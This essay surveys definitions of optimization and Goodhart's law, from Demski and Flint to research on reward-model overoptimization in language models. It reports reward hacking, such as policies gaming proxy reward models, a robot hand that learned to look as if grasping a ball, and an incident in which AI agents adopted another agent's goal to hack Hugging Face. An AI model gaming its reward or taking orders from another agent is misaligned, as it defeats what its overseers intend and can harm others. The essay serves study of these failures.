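Abram Demski replied to that paper in *Selection vs Control* (2019). He thinks people use "optimization" for two kinds of process, and that Hubinger and colleagues defined only one.

A *selection* process can try any of its options and see how good each is. Trying one doesn't change the value of the others, and only the final choice matters. A *control* process gets only one course of events, and each decision affects which decisions are available later. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to turn its sensor readings into steering as it flies and can't go back to try another route. The ministry that picks pupils from a list is selecting, while the school that rewrites its lessons over several years is controlling.

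In selection, we can inspect the options and the objective, so we can compare the output with an option picked at random. A controller takes only one course of action, so the alternatives are hypothetical. It also may not represent any objective, in which case an observer has to infer or choose one, and Demski says there is no "correct" choice.

Demski goes through a series of cases. Bottle caps have no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat has both, and a rule for correcting the temperature. Plants are like very complicated thermostats, with no target written down anywhere. A guided missile may keep track of where its target is and still steer by fixed formulas, without comparing plans. A chess program is a controller over the course of a game, because every move it plays counts, but it chooses each move by searching. Demski thinks systems start to look like agents somewhere before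 the chess program in this series.

Selection and control processes often contain each other. Engineers find good controllers by searching through many candidates. A good search algorithm is also a kind of controller, because each option it evaluates uses up computing time that it can't get back. When a controller searches inside a model of the world, we can judge it by how well its plan does in the model or by how well the plan does in reality. Demski thinks people who confuse selection with control often mix up these two tests.

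He tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact, and found problems with each. Selection usually has better feedback, but some search algorithms work with noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. In selection, earlier choices don't change the value of later ones. But the same is true of someone choosing between slot machines with fixed odds, and that person is controlling, because every pull wins or loses real money. The best criterion he found is that every result counts in control, while only the last one counts in selection. Natural selection is a counterexample even to this, because it is clearly selection but happens continuously in the real world. He also wondered whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

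Manheim took up the distinction in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (2019). He places gradient descent somewhere between the two because it moves through the options step by step, but he still counts it as selection in nearly all applications. He adds another case, *direct solution*, which involves neither comparing candidates nor steering a course. For example, one can find the lowest point of x² − 6x + 10 by setting its slope, 2x − 6, equal to zero, which gives x = 3. Manheim credits control systems with less optimization than Demski does. He says that most current ones don't optimize much and "simply execute an adaptive program".

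### Wherever there is a feedback loop

Gordon Worley preferred one broad notion of optimization to two narrower ones. In the thread under Sotala's post, he first described optimization as making the world more likely to be one way than another. Demski pointed out that almost anything does that. Worley then said more precisely that optimization occurs wherever there is a feedback loop, a process whose effects come back to influence it. Demski thought this was better but still didn't capture what people mean by "optimization."

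Negative feedback pushes a quantity back towards some level. If only negative feedback loops count as optimization, then all optimization is homeostasis, like a thermostat holding a room at 20 degrees. That leaves out goals where more is better, such as maximizing a firm's profit.

If the definition also includes positive feedback loops, which amplify a change, then the spread of snow on a planet with plenty of water counts as optimization. Snow makes the surface more reflective, so the planet absorbs less heat and gets colder, and more snow forms. Demski wasn't certain it would be wrong to call this optimization, but it doesn't seem like a typical case.

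Guess-and-check search is one of the simplest forms of optimization, and it has no obvious loop. A program could generate a million random bridge designs, test each one, and keep the strongest. Finding a good design on one try doesn't help it find a better one on the next.

A difficulty remains because feedback loops depend on observation, and people can aim at things nobody will observe for a very long time, such as Demski's example of a future with a flourishing galactic civilization. A planner who keeps looking for better plans may have a feedback loop in their head. But an agent could also have a hardwired policy, a fixed rule for what to do in each situation, that happens to steer towards the distant goal. This agent would have no loop through the goal and no internal loop that refines a plan. The agent and its surroundings do affect each other, but Demski notes that "the same could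 be said of a rock". By Yudkowsky's measure, the agent still optimizes, because the world ends up surprisingly high in the ordering.

Worley accepted all of these as optimization, and took the difficulties as a sign that some more general idea lies behind feedback loops. Another commenter in the thread, Shmi, had already compared Goodhart's law to an amplifier with very high gain and no feedback circuit, whose output goes straight to its limit, and called this "open-loop optimization". That phrase contradicts itself under Worley's definition, but it fits Bob fairly well, since he computed the best investment from his model once and put everything into it.

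### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any state in a large *basin of attraction* to some state in a smaller *target set*, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever is being optimized, so the definition doesn't require identifying which object is the optimizer.

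One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with the estimate x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it. In most software, changing a variable in the middle of a calculation usually has no effect, produces a wrong answer or crashes the program. Flint says that the basin contains every number the computer can store, although he says elsewhere in the essay that every basin has an edge. The basin is actually smaller. With his step size of 0.001, overwriting the estimate with −1 leads the program to −1.414, the other root. Overwriting it with 0 makes the program stop at once, because the slope there is zero, and overwriting it with 100 makes the estimates grow without limit.

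The same description fits a crew building a house on a sealed site with all the food and materials they need. If someone takes down a wall, the crew puts it back up. The description doesn't fit billiard balls rolling around a table, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. It also doesn't fit a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push.

Flint gives two reasons why a bottle cap doesn't count as an optimizing system. The target set, with the water inside the bottle, is no smaller than the basin, and nothing brings back a water molecule that gets out. He thinks the question of whether the liver is the optimizer has no answer, like the question of whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. A person who is trying to earn money forms an optimizing system together with the rest of the economy, and the liver is a necessary part of that system.

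A ball in a valley qualifies as an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, and so a stronger optimizer, because the robot can move the ball past a barrier that would otherwise stop it. The new system is also easier to *retarget*, since a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top instead, while no tiny change to the ball alone would make it roll somewhere else.

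Robustness also helps distinguish a thermostat from a cup of coffee. Hot coffee cools to room temperature from any starting temperature, and does so again if someone reheats it, so the cup and the room form an optimizing system. But if the room gets ten degrees colder, the coffee ends up ten degrees colder too, whereas a thermostat keeps the room at the same temperature when the weather gets colder.

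A later reviewer of Flint's essay objected that its definition only describes an *attractor*, a standard idea in the mathematics of systems that change over time. The reviewer thought the definition left out the most important feature of agents, their ability to learn, which lets them steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one they are in. If we ignore this, the risks from optimization include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different solutions from the risks of AI.

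Biologists have run into the same difficulty. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses Heylighen's account, which equates goal-directedness with convergence to an attractor, but only in systems far from equilibrium. This restriction is meant to exclude a ball in a bowl, but it also excludes the creatures of Lenia, a simulated world of moving patterns that hold their shape, because Lenia has no obvious equivalent of energy. The paper suggests that the shape of the attractor's basin might be enough to distinguish a creature from a ball, but leaves the question open. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats return to an attractor as too permissive a test of agency, and proposes testing instead whether a system continually rebuilds the organization its survival depends on.

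These are objections to equating attractors with agency, which Flint doesn't do. He says that a tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists attractors among the difficult cases and calls them "boring optimization". On that view the ball does optimize, but nobody finds it surprising or impressive.

### The same cases under every definition

In the table, "ordinary use" means what most people would probably say. The chess table is the hardwired policy, and "algebra" is Manheim's direct solution.

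| Case | Ordinary use | Internal search | Selection or control | Feedback loop | Flint's optimizing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock on a beach | No | No | Neither | No | No |
| Ball in a valley | No | No | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Bottle cap | No | No | Neither | No | No |
| Thermostat | Borderline | No | Control | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Selection | Yes | Yes |
| Natural selection | Usually | Loosely | Selection | Yes | Unclear |
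| Chess table | Usually | No | Control | Not through its goal | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Both | Unclear | Yes |
| Algebra | Yes | No | Neither | No | No |

Several entries are debatable. A chess program reacts to the board, but so does the table, and much of the program's search consists of checking one move after another. Both satisfy Flint's definition only against weaker opponents, since otherwise the game doesn't tend towards a win. Whether natural selection satisfies the definition is unclear, because similar populations can adapt in very different ways, which makes it hard to name a target set more specific than "well adapted".

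No column matches ordinary use in every row. Internal search wrongly excludes the chess table, feedback loops and Flint's definition wrongly include the ball, and every definition gets algebra wrong. Demski's distinction comes closest, and with Manheim's extra case it would match in every row. But Demski offers two clusters of examples and no exact criterion, so the column records judgments about which examples a case resembles, and those judgments would probably agree with ordinary use anyway.

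The definitions also differ in whether someone has to supply the goal. Under the internal search definition, nobody does, because the system contains the objective, although it may be hard to find inside a large neural network. A selection process also contains its objective, but a controller often doesn't. An observer can infer the goal of a negative feedback system from the level it returns to, but a positive feedback loop only pushes in a direction and has no such level.

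Flint's target set comes from the system's own behaviour, so his definition doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The definition stops working for goals without a limit. Flint notes that a person who wants to make money has no highest acceptable bank balance. If we set the target at a million dollars or more, we have chosen that threshold ourselves instead of finding it in the person's behaviour. Inferring a goal from behaviour also makes it harder to say how strongly a system optimizes. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a ball that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one. These frequencies could be turned into something like a utility function, but the commenter thought it would be "a bit circular" to then measure the ball's optimization against it.

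The definition based on search is too narrow for Goodhart's law. Suppose a thermostat next to a lamp keeps its sensor at 20 degrees while the rest of the room falls to 15. The sensor reading is a proxy for the room's temperature, and the thermostat has kept the proxy on target while missing the goal. It did this without searching, since it never compared any options.

### "Hardly anything is just optimization"

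Even a good definition of optimization might explain little about the things it covers. In the thread under Sotala's post, Demski argued that calling something optimization "often hardly explains anything about it" and that another description would often explain much more.

Demski starts with logic. Someone may search for a proof, but the rules that make the proof valid don't maximize anything. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is less clear. Suppose you think that rain and no rain are equally likely, and then see a dark cloud that is three times as likely if it is going to rain. Your probability of rain should go up to 75 per cent. If you were picking the best hypothesis, you would settle on rain. Demski calls the update a proportional response to the evidence. He grants that one can "sort of" describe it as optimization. Someone who will be scored by the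 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happens does best by reporting 75 per cent, but this only describes the same rule in another way.

Demski doubts that even machine learning is a clear case of optimization, because its real aim is to generalize. He thinks this aim affects which methods engineers use. Some methods add a penalty to the quantity that training reduces, for example to discourage very large parameter values, and these still optimize a function. Others, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, don't take that form. Engineers use them because the resulting networks generalize better.

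Demski takes a similar view of evolution. It can look like a poor optimizer, but he is struck by how well its products generalize rather than how well they score on any measurable objective. He thinks describing evolution as learning is about as useful as describing it as optimization. Theories of rational decision do end by picking the action with the highest score, but much happens before that, and Demski asks whether the last step is enough to justify calling the whole process optimization.

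Dagon had begun with the opposite view, that feedback mechanisms, evolution and the standard decision theories are all optimizers, and that each momentary human decision is an optimization calculation in the brain. After Demski's reply, Dagon agreed that forming beliefs isn't about optimization and withdrew the claim about decisions as too strong, but still suggested that "intentionality is an optimization process".

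Worley agreed that logic and Bayesian updating aren't optimization, but argued that this is because they work on the map rather than the territory, and so don't push the world towards a particular state. This can't be the whole explanation, because training a neural network to predict the weather also improves a map, and it does so by gradient descent, which is a clear example of optimization.

Demski's claim is compatible with Goodhart's law because a process can optimize a proxy in one part and do something else in others. When engineers train a network, gradient descent optimizes the proxy, while dropout and held-out examples are meant to limit overfitting. So asking how much of a process is optimization may be more useful than asking whether the whole process is.

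### Scoring goal-directedness

Since 2024, several researchers have tried to measure the extent to which a system pursues a goal. One motive is that AI systems now acquire goals that no person gave them. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal that another AI agent had given them, which was to hack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Levine regards agency as a matter of degree, from thermostats to chess programs to people, and thinks that mathematicians should try to define "goal" and "belief" precisely.

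MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps to predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, works as follows for a single decision with n options:

1. Choose a candidate utility function.
2. For each number β, build a model that picks an option with probability proportional to e^(β × the option's expected utility). This is the model of Maria's evenings again.
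3. Find the β whose model best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Score the system by how much better this model predicts than random guessing.

The score is the maximum over β of E[log p_β(d)] − log(1/n), where p_β(d) is the probability the model assigns to the system's choice d, and E is the average over what the system does.

The paper's example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model assigns that move a probability of 80 per cent, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Predicting 50 per cent for each side gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

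A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. Maria, who watches television four nights out of five, therefore scores 0.19 both for wanting television and for wanting sleep. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives a negative score to anything that does worse than chance. Under that variant, her score for sleep is −0.19, which matches what she does in the evening rather than what she says in the morning.

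The measure can use a whole class of utility functions, or a set of variables the system might care about, instead of a single candidate function. The system's score is then the highest it gets for any function in the class. But someone has to choose the class. If it includes every function of the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, just as a stone perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the actions and using variables such as where the mouse ends up. They warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes wouldn't be very informative, because the text is the model's action.

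They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and gave the agent an optimal policy each time. Its score for the actual goal fell as the goal got bigger, because more policies would have done well, which made success weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. But the score stayed high when they used the best-fitting utility function from a class. The agent always went for the nearest goal squares, which made it look strongly directed towards those squares alone.

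The score depends only on behaviour, so the chess table and the chess program score the same. A thermostat that switches the heating on exactly when the room is cold scores as high as the perfect mouse, while a bottle cap, which has no options, scores zero.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score is objective. They object that in a maze with no cheese, every possible behaviour scores zero, which is also the maximum there, so all behaviours are equally directed towards cheese. This objection is hard to accept, because MacDermott and colleagues present the score as evidence about a system, and a maze without cheese provides none. A more serious problem is that a mouse that runs to the cheese may want any cheese, that particular piece, or just to stop being hungry, and the score doesn't distinguish these goals unless the experiment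 does. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable when two mice have to guess each other's moves.

Looking inside the system might avoid some of this, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that too. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the same goal can take too many internal forms for a probe to recognize. The experiment only weakly supports such a general conclusion, because the "goals" were two ways of sorting artificial data points.

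*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behaviour can in principle reveal an agent's goal, but only if the agent is a perfect maximizer, its behaviour carries over perfectly to new settings, and the observer sees everything and can design those settings. It therefore also searches language models for internal representations related to a goal, without assuming a particular reward function. Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure in 2025 that does need a known task. It first tests what a model is able to do, then compares its performance on the task with the best that those abilities would allow. This distinguishes a model that can't do the task from one that doesn't fully use its abilities.

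In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that deciding whether a thermostat is an agent requires four choices, which they call a reference frame: where the thermostat ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. If any goal counted as meaningful, a broken thermostat that always sets the heating to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock.

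The term comes from physics, where speed also depends on a frame of reference and is still real. Choosing what counts as a meaningful goal is quite different from choosing a frame for measuring speed, because it can settle the answer by itself. If the rule accepts the rock's goal as meaningful, the rock passes that part of the test. Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, though they don't claim a formal proof, and they leave open how to make it. They mention one possible principle, which is to prefer the frame that predicts best. MacDermott and colleagues compute something close to this, but someone still has to choose the variables for their measure.

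## Why optimization pressure has no single scale

People usually describe Goodhart's law as saying that more optimization pressure leads to worse results. Neth draws curves for the proxy and the true utility against "optimization power". The proxy keeps rising, while the true utility rises for a while and then falls. But the axis has no units, and anyone who wants to stop optimizing before true utility falls needs to know what to measure.

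### Three numbers for one procedure

Scott Garrabrant often thinks of optimization as drawing options at random and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. In a passage Manheim quotes, Garrabrant says he might call picking the best of 2ⁿ draws "n bits of optimization", but he doubts that this process models most optimization well. For example, it doesn't look much like gradient descent, which improves one option through many small adjustments.

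The number of bits is ambiguous even for random draws. Suppose a program draws 1,000 options from a continuous distribution, so there are no ties, and keeps the best. Counting draws gives log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits.

Yudkowsky's measure gives a different figure. It scores an option as −ln q, where q is the chance that a fresh random draw would match or beat it. Across random draws, q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −ln q behaves like the lifetime of a lamp that lasts 1 unit of time on average and is no more likely to fail as it ages. The winner has the highest score, so it corresponds to the last of 1,000 such lamps to fail. If all the lamps are lit together, the first failure takes 1/1,000 of a unit on average, the next takes another 1/999, and so on, until the last lamp burns alone for an average of 1 unit. The winner's average score is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … +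 1/1,000, or about 7.49 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, so this is about 10.8 bits.

We could also use KL divergence to compare the distribution of winners with the distribution of ordinary draws. Let u be the share of the baseline that an option beats. For an ordinary draw, u has density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all fall below the winner. The divergence is the winner's average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so

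KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is 5.91 nats, or about 8.5 bits.

The disagreement is harmless when we only compare large samples with larger ones, because doubling n adds about one bit on all three measures. But the measures have different zero points. A single random draw scores 0 bits by counting or by KL divergence, but 1.44 bits by average improbability. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence makes a much bigger difference. The formula becomes n − 1 − ln n in nats, which puts the best of 1,000 draws at 1,431 bits, and doubling n roughly doubles the score.

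None of these numbers determines how high the proxy gets. The best of 1,000 draws is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean if proxy scores follow a bell curve, and 6.5 if they follow the lamps' distribution. So perhaps we should measure pressure by the proxy score itself.

### The same score reached another way

Garrabrant became interested in the question because he worried about AI systems that model people. Suppose one system designs rockets to a written specification, and people search its designs for one they approve of. Another system also contains an accurate model of a human and optimizes its designs for that human's approval. Garrabrant suspected that approval would mean less in the second case, because a local search might find designs that win approval without being any better.

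To test this, Garrabrant proposed comparing options that have the same proxy score but that different methods have found. Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen then wrote code to do it:

1. For the true value, they used a small neural network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of ten neurons each. They first trained it on 1,023 random data points, because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy could copy them too easily.
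2. For the proxy, they trained a second network of the same shape to match the first at only 50 points.
3. They drew a million random inputs and recorded both values for each.
4. They took the same million inputs, improved each with 50 steps of gradient descent on the proxy, and recorded both values again.
5. They sorted all the results into narrow bands by proxy score and compared the average true value within each band.

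When the results were averaged over ten repetitions, the inputs optimized by gradient descent had fairly consistently lower true value than the random inputs with the same proxy score.

Taking the best of 100 random draws didn't have this effect, and couldn't have, because the winner is a typical option among those with the same high proxy score. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this, because it can move towards particular kinds of high-scoring options.

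Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen then trained the proxy to match the true function's gradients at the sampled points instead of its values. The gradients measure how steeply the function's value changes in each direction. This reversed the effect, and gradient descent found inputs that did better on the true function than random inputs with the same proxy score.

Replying to Garrabrant's question, John Maxwell offered an explanation that fits both results. The slope of a proxy is the slope of the true value plus the slope of the error. Where the error is steeper, gradient descent mostly follows the error's slope. A proxy that matches the true value at 50 points may still have badly wrong slopes, and training it on gradients corrects them.

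The functions were arbitrary, so we can't conclude from this experiment which method is safer in general. But two methods reached the same proxy score and did different amounts of damage, so the proxy score can't be a universal measure of optimization pressure.

### Manheim's signs of pressure

Manheim had a related objection to counting bits. Gradient descent examines one neighbourhood closely and ignores the rest, so it never ranks all 2ⁿ states. An optimizer that searches a small region in fine detail might miss a much better region that a cruder optimizer finds. Manheim would call the cruder one more powerful, but didn't know how to define a measure that reflects this.

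Charlie Steiner asked in a comment why entropy couldn't be used to measure optimization. Training narrows the distribution of a neural network's parameters, and the amount of narrowing looks like a good measure of the optimization done. Manheim answered that this measure can't be compared directly with Yudkowsky's bits, which are about states of the world. A lucky starting point can also make training converge unreasonably fast.

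Manheim suggested signs of high pressure rather than a way to measure it. One sign is a proxy score that is unusually high compared with most of the available options, because a tall, narrow peak may be something strange instead of a real improvement. Another is very large or very small inputs. Manheim did not count a long search as a sign, because it may only mean that the problem is hard or the search inefficient.

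Maxwell questioned that last point by citing early stopping, which means ending a network's training before it has fully fitted its data. This often makes the network do better on new cases. Demski thought this was a good point. Search time may be a reasonable guide when one method works longer on one problem, but a poor one when the methods or problems differ.

Some failures need hardly any optimization pressure. Manheim uses the example of filling a cup to show how causal failures differ from extremal ones. Suppose someone judges success by how close the water is to the rim. If they pour for too long, the water spills, which is an extremal failure. But they might also move the cup next to a wall to catch more water, and break it against the wall. This is a causal failure, because they changed something that had to stay fixed for the water level to be a good measure. The cup could break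 this way when it is only half full, so the amount of pressure, in any unit, would not have predicted the failure.

### The scale for language models

Developers of language models have a practical scale for optimization pressure. They usually train a *reward model* on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answers people prefer, then optimize the language model to get high scores from it. They measure how far the language model has moved by the KL divergence between its new distribution of answers and the original one.

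Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this scale to plot the response. Human judgments were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

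They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, so the KL divergence is the ln n − (n − 1)/n derived above. In reinforcement learning, repeated small updates make high-scoring answers more likely. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted the gold scores were

- d(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
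- d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning,

with α and β depending on the method and on the proxy.

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for samples of up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

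If the proxy's only error were independent bell-curve noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, as education did in the school example, so something else must cause the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimization produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

They also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further from the original than best-of-n sampling does for the same gain or damage. Some changes, perhaps including a switch from American to British spelling, add distance without affecting either reward. Conversely, a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

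The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score, but they still don't coincide. Reinforcement learning at first needs a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaks higher. This agrees with what Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen found in much smaller networks.

The gold model is a stand-in for human judgment, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. The curves therefore show how optimizing one reward model eventually lowers the score from another, which is almost exactly Steiner's Relative Goodhart. Even human labels can differ from what the labellers want. For example, when people trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, it learned only to look as if it was grasping it. The peak of the gold curve may therefore not be where people would have wanted the optimization to stop.

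### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too, but a curve of the best-of-n form fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. In place of the gold reward, the researchers measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, which is also a proxy.

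The same KL divergence can also have different effects on different models. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports less consistent results for a training method that doesn't penalize divergence from the original model. KL divergence grew steadily without immediate collapse at 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but similar amounts accompanied severe overoptimization at 2.8 billion.

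What had been missing was a formula for how the safe distance depends on the quality of the proxy. Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons gave better results, but found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. Someone learns about the rewards only through M comparisons between pairs of answers, and can move at most K nats from the original model. The average gain is then at most

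σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing the t that minimizes this bound gives a limit of σ√(2K). For the best of 1,000 draws, K is 5.91, so the limit is 3.4 standard deviations, slightly above the 3.2 that a perfect judge would get.

M limits the gain because the comparisons provide no information about answers that don't appear in them. At most 2M answers appear, and about 2pM of those are relevant, so the gain can't exceed the expected gain from picking the best of 2pM answers. Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves a gain within a constant factor of the combined limit.

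On this account, the budget K should grow like the logarithm of pM, so with five hundred times as many comparisons it should rise by only about 6.2 nats. A KL divergence that is modest for a proxy with plenty of data can therefore be excessive for a proxy with little.

They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fit the peak gold score with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.571 for growth proportional to M. Plain log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) had a clearer advantage when the labels had no noise.

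The theory explains a plateau better than a fall. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of the reward given the comparisons, so a larger budget may stop helping but never does harm. Real proxies are worse estimates. The experiments also located each peak by using the gold model, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses a different scale. It defines optimization pressure as e^(−α), where α is how strongly the method favours random behaviour over reward. The pressure approaches 0 when behaviour is nearly random and 1 when it only maximizes the proxy. As pressure increased in small simulated grids, trees and random environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

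They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function increases in a fixed direction. An optimizer that increases the proxy reward moves straight until it reaches a face, then turns and moves along it. The true reward may start to fall at any of these turns, and where they occur depends on the environment as well as on the optimization pressure.

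### A response without a dose

One can avoid the question of scale by asking only where optimization ends up. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) does this in its model of incomplete proxies, which Neth borrowed. In the model, a robot changes the world over time by an unspecified route and at an unspecified speed. The model assumes only that the robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as resources allow.

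One of their examples is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and value the sum of the four. Resources limit the sum of their squares to 100. Suppose the four start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Maximizing the proxy raises both to 7.07 but reduces diversity and well-being to zero, so the total falls to 14.1.

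Their main theorem gives conditions under which such losses have no limit. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be *compact*, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, nobody can keep trading one attribute for another forever and stay above the chosen level. The theorem states that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level of utility, maximizing the proxy will bring utility below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

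In Neth's example world, the true value is the sum of happiness and beauty. Maximizing happiness alone gives a true value of about 4.25 if beauty cannot fall below 0, about −5.7 if it can fall to −10, and about −95.7 if it can fall to −100. Happiness hardly changes across these cases, because each further reduction in beauty frees fewer resources than the last.

Neth thinks the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it shows only what would happen if omitted attributes could fall far enough. In the actual world they may not be able to fall that far, and maximizing the proxy may even be an improvement. The recommendation example has a similar problem. The theorem requires costs to rise with every attribute, but the example's sum of squares also grows as an attribute falls further below zero. The system therefore gains nothing by making well-being negative,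 and the total ends at 14.1 however low well-being could go.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. Suppose we squeeze the sum of happiness and beauty into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. Every state keeps its place in the ranking, and maximizing happiness is still a mistake from the same starting points, but the condition now fails. So whether the condition holds depends on more than the preference ordering.

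Neth's replacement conditions require less information. *Minimal Balance* holds when every best reachable state has some omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best state, though it may still improve on today's state. Applying this condition requires knowing only which reachable states are best. *Actual Balance* is Neth's name for the earlier condition that requires only a ranking and implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than today.

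These results concern the long run. Neth says that without further assumptions about the path, nothing follows about how quickly the harm arrives. A minister who accepts Actual Balance knows that maximizing test scores will eventually do harm, but doesn't know whether next year's push for higher scores will.

### When a tiny dose is enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a higher proxy score may not reflect any real improvement, even when a language model has a small KL divergence from the original model and so should behave much as it did before. The result applies when the proxy's error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then get an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

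For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. An error above a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that produces an error that large once in 10,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy score by about 150. Its KL divergence from the original policy is about 10⁻⁴ × ln(10⁻⁴/10⁻¹⁸), or 0.003 nats, compared with 5.9 nats for choosing the best of 1,000 draws.

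The true value has hardly changed. If it follows a bell curve, the limit of σ√(2K) means its average can change by at most 0.08 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for a policy that gets an enormous proxy score but has no more true value than the original model. This outcome isn't inevitable, because other policies also score well, and which one emerges depends on the training.

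If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, loosening the penalty on KL divergence raises the true value without limit, provided the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper bound. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises that with light-tailed errors "you can go full speed ahead".

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found that the scores were broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings that one of the models greatly overrated. The best string they found was so improbable that using it one time in a hundred would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A better search might find strings that inflate the reward more.

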